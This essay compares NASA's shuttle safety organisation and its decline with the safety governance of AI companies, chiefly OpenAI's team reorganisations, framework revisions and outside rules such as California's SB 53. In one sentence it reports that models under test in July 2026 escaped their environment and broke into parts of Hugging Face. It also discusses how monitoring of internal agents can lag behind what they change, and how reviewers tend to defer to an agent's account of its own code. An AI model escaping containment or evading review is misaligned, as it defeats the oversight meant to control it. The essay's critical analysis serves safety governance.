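OpenAI paused training in August 2026, and in September it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These outcomes do not establish who made the decisions, because OpenAI's rules let its leadership hold a model back without an order from the SSC. If the executives decided alone, the two cases show restraint by leaders, which Gehman did not want NASA to rely on. An order from the SSC against the executives' wishes would be much stronger evidence of independent authority to stop work.

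### A veto that nobody uses

NASA's record also raises the possibility that people with a veto will see no reason to use it. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan draws on her research into Challenger and her work on the Columbia Board's staff. She finds that people throughout NASA knew about the O-ring erosion and the loss of foam, and that each shuttle that came home safely strengthened their belief that the damage was acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

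NASA could stop flights for a danger it recognised. According to Covault's article, it had just grounded the shuttles for three months because of cracks in the liners of hydrogen pipes. But it treated foam as a maintenance problem. The flight readiness review had four levels, encouraged argument and was open to all, yet it repeatedly approved flights with both defects. Its members depended on the project groups for data and analysis. Safety staff also depended on others, since they could not run their own tests and generally heard about a problem only after engineers had classed it as serious.

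It follows, though Vaughan does not say so, that a safety office whose approval was also required might still have approved both shuttle launches. That was probably more likely with Columbia. Before the Challenger launch, engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings and argued against launching the night before, so a safety officer with a veto would have had something to act on. Vaughan found no similar trail of memos about foam before Columbia flew. The Columbia Board suggested part of the answer when it remarked that, in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to test the wing panels themselves, which the Board did only after the accident.

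AI companies have a similar dependence. Carlucci and colleagues describe how reviewers who read an AI agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code itself tend to confirm what the agent meant to do, even when they have plenty of time to check. A committee that reads a company's summary of its own test results could easily do the same. Christiano's appointment to the SSC may help, because someone who already doubts the accepted view is more likely to question the summary, but he still needs access to the evidence behind it.

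### Models already at work

Authority over releases also doesn't cover the period when a company uses a model internally. Carlucci and colleagues study this period because the model may then be able to change the company's code, its infrastructure and perhaps the systems that train and test its successors. Some agents work for hours or days at a time, and they note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a change may enter the shared code before a warning arrives. The monitoring may also still be tuned to the old model when the company switches to a new one.

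Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from the public did not by itself settle whether OpenAI's staff could use it. California's frontier AI law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to summarise them every quarter. The summaries give the state information, but Carlucci and colleagues could not find anyone named in the public record as responsible for the assessments, let alone anyone required to act on them.

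The Columbia Board wanted a safety function that could intervene during a flight as well as before it. For an AI company, the equivalent would be the power to withdraw a model from internal work or limit what it may do there. Carlucci and colleagues derive a similar requirement from their hazard analysis. If a model proves more capable than its safeguards allow for, the company must detect this and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Restricting it would slow the teams that rely on it, so the person who gives that order should not answer to them.

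## How safety groups lose their force over time

An accident report may describe a weak safety group that was once much stronger. After the Apollo fire of 1967, NASA had one of the best system-safety programmes of its time. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that by 2003 the name remained, but most of the important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors. They explain the decline with feedback loops, chains of cause and effect that lead back to where they began.

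### How success weakens safety

One loop starts with pressure on a programme to do more. Managers raise the launch rate, the launches go well, and people come to expect that rate or a higher one, so the pressure grows. In another loop, engineers fix safety problems, fewer things go wrong, and people begin to think the danger is over and safety work is less necessary. Managers who need money or time for launches then take it from safety.

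A cut in safety work may take years to cause an accident, so managers may not soon notice the mistake. Each year without an accident makes the cut seem harmless and the next cut easier to justify. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, compare such delays with steering a ship down a narrow channel. The ship responds slowly, so an anxious helmsman turns the rudder further and overshoots.

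The shuttle's history fits this account. The shuttle programme's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade. In 1995 reviewers led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, called the shuttle "about as safe as today's technology will provide" and recommended a smaller safety organisation. They dismissed people who raised concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". At times one system-safety engineer supported a whole field centre.

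Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) turned the loops into a computer model in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. In the model, risk repeatedly rose unnoticed as safety efforts shrank. They concluded that a programme needs careful safety scrutiny just when it seems most successful. However, Leveson and her co-authors drew the loops after the Columbia accident, and the loops seem to fit almost any decline. The loops explain less well why some organisations, such as Naval Reactors, kept up their safety effort through decades of success.

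### A review panel changes hands

NASA's System Safety Review Panel lost its independence in small steps. NASA set it up in 1981 to examine new hazards in the shuttle and to judge the engineers' reasons for declaring a hazard closed. At first the safety offices supplied its members and chair. Then the shuttle programme asked to send advisers. After a few years programme representatives were serving as members, and eventually they began to lead it. By 2000 the shuttle programme office was responsible for the panel, and programme representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. A member of the programme office chaired the panel, although a NASA-wide rule forbade this. NASA dropped a proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes only after an uproar.

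The early steps probably seemed reasonable, since programme engineers knew the shuttle well. But safety staff control a panel's decisions when engineers only advise it, and they lose that control once the programme has a majority. The panel's scope also shrank to "out-of-family" problems, meaning ones that engineers had not already met and analysed. Foam had been coming off the tank for 20 years, so NASA classed it as "in-family" and the panel could not review it.

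NASA also left waivers in force for years without rechecking them. The agency tracked 5,396 of the shuttle's roughly 20,000 critical items, and 4,222 of those could have led to the loss of the vehicle. It granted waivers for critical parts that engineers could neither redesign nor replace, and at the time of the Columbia accident 3,222 items had waivers. More than 36 percent of these waivers, or at least 1,160, had gone ten years without a review. Foam loss also had a waiver, because every repair NASA tried had failed.

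### Simulating a new authority

After Columbia, NASA followed the Board's advice and created an Independent Technical Authority (ITA), which took control of technical requirements and waivers from the programmes. The Chief Engineer delegated this authority to senior specialists called technical warrant holders. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on the projects. NASA asked Leveson's group to work out how to tell whether the ITA was succeeding, and the ITA programme paid for part of the research.

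Dulac and colleagues began with four ways such a body could fail. It might approve something unsafe, or forbid something safe and so lose support within the agency. It might also take too long to decide, or decide well but have too little effect on how NASA built and flew the shuttle. They considered how each part of NASA involved in safety decisions could fail in these ways, and identified 250 specific risks. They then built a larger computer model with nine connected parts, including the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, the skills of the safety staff and the standing of the ITA.

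The group ran this model 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the ITA by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than 75 percent of the runs, the ITA succeeded for a long time. Its influence rose quickly, slipped as people grew complacent and then held steady, while risk stayed low. In one typical run, the system had no serious incident or accident until around month 850, about 70 years in, when ageing equipment caused problems that were hard to remove.

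In the remaining runs, the ITA started well and then collapsed because it lacked some combination of resources, staff and support. Accidents followed, and managers put more money into safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use it well. Overwhelmed with problems, they issued many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

Waivers therefore give a late warning, since in the model they piled up only once risk was rising fast. The number of problems under investigation rose earlier. As it grew, trusted agents fell behind and cut corners, which left more problems unsolved. But this number can be misleading, because it stays low if nobody reports problems to the warrant holders.

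The ITA's ability to keep recruiting the best engineers was one of the most promising early indicators of whether it was losing force. Employees know which assignments carry prestige, so strong candidates may lose interest in a group while its decisions still look sound. NASA could track this through job applications, turnover and the quality of the people it appointed.

The analysis also found a weakness in the use of trusted agents. Warrant holders had managers and budgets separate from the programmes, but trusted agents did their ITA work alongside their project jobs. Balancing the two under a heavy workload could make them less alert to safety problems. Programme pressure could still influence a well-protected warrant holder through the information these agents supplied.

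These results come from a model, not from observing NASA. The 75 percent figure depends on the starting values and on the choice to vary them by 30 percent, so it does not mean that the real ITA had a 75 percent chance of success. The group built the model partly from NASA's written plan and their own experience of the agency, and acknowledged that the warning signs still needed testing on a real organisation.

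NASA soon replaced the real ITA. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, the agency moved technical authority into the field centres' own engineering organisations but kept the funding separate from the programmes. In June 2006 the Chief Engineer and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed a shuttle launch because foam might come off the tank. Michael Card had approached O'Connor about Columbia's foam in 2003, and this time O'Connor objected openly. Griffin overruled both officials, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely.

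The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the new arrangement made flights safer. Two of the first 113 flights were lost, so even if nothing had improved, the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has also reorganised its safety work repeatedly. In 2023 it founded the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported that the team never got what it was promised, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny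 products’ over AI safety*, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into broader research (Fortune, 2024).

That October the company disbanded its AGI readiness team, which considered how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that outperforms people at most work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and said that OpenAI was not ready, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and assigned the members to other roles, as Ropek reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left the company in July.

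The Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, is a harder case because accounts of what happened to it conflict. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and OpenAI denied it. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its own story and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described the dispute. Both sides agree that different senior staff now handle biological risk and cybersecurity. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team had the whole picture any more, but OpenAI replied that these leaders all report to its head of safety.

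OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had already merged safety and research under one vice president in July. The company also talked about streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

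Integration is a respectable reason for reorganising, and Leveson also wants safety staff close to the technical work. But the shuttle programme could have given the same reason when it joined the review panel. To tell erosion from sensible reorganisation, an outsider would need to know how each change affected the group's budget and computing power, whom its leader reports to, and whether that leader can still delay a project. A safety team that moves into research may gain influence if it keeps its own resources and a way to reach the board. If its leader must now ask the head of research for computing time, the team depends on the people whose work it checks. A reorganisation can also leave nobody responsible for a task such as judging how a model's cyber and self-improvement abilities might combine.

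Departures are easier to see from outside. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four senior ones: Achiam; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the ethics head; and Sandhini Agarwal, who led the SAG in spring 2025. David Robinson, who had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, followed in October 2026. He called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

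OpenAI had also just fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Achiam replied that the type of information mattered and that the company had not disclosed enough, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on Robinson's resignation.

By the standard of the ITA simulation, these departures are a bad sign. They are also not new. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety were "increasingly marginalized". But hires matter as well as resignations, which attract more press coverage. Christiano's appointment to the SSC would be a good sign. Comparing turnover and applications in the safety teams with those in the rest of the company would be more informative than listing well-known names.

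OpenAI's safety effort has recently grown in other respects. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Until then, the company had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that monitors all such training and testing for its more capable models. The system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Given Leveson's loops, we would expect a large effort soon after an incident. A better test will be whether OpenAI keeps up the monitoring after a year or two without one, when it could use that computing power for something else.

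### When a company rewrites its own thresholds

Marais and Leveson describe a related decline, in which an organisation that struggles to meet a safety goal lowers the goal. Its managers may regard the change as an improvement. Safety frameworks are open to this because the companies that write them can also revise them. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities it tracks and added the clause about rivals' releases. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the company's safeguards against misuse. OpenAI called the framework a "living document" that it expected to keep updating.

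In August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision of its framework, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It said that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, and that the new version would bring together safeguards for training and release. That is a sensible aim, because the Hugging Face incident happened during testing. OpenAI did not wait for the new version before judging Astra. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company decided by 1 September that the model met the existing threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

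The timing still makes such revisions hard to judge. A company learns most about a threshold when a model comes close to it, which is also when the company has the most to lose by keeping it. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to guard against about a week before releasing the first model under that standard. Readers could judge these changes more easily if companies showed which old requirements the next model would have failed.

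### Standards from outside

Leveson proposes tying safety goals to standards that somebody outside the organisation sets and enforces. Marais and Leveson argue that this makes the goals harder to lower, or at least makes any lowering more visible.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, mainly does the latter. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company's internal governance ensures that it is followed. If a company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

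The law also forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and directors must receive regular reports on those concerns. Marais and Leveson give some evidence that such protection matters. When American aviation regulators promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, the number of reports tripled, and when they withdrew the promise, it fell to about a sixth.

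The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more of a company's internal structure. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company can meet this requirement by making an executive who does not run research or product development responsible for monitoring these risks. This is close to Leveson's principle of independence from project management.

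Neither set of rules gives a company's safety group the power to stop a release that the company's leaders want. The rules also don't cover everything a company has promised. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond its legal duties, so it may be able to weaken some of those practices without publishing the justification that California requires. Marais and Leveson's example of an outside standard is nuclear power, where government regulators set minimum safety requirements, whereas California mostly holds each AI company to a standard that the company wrote.
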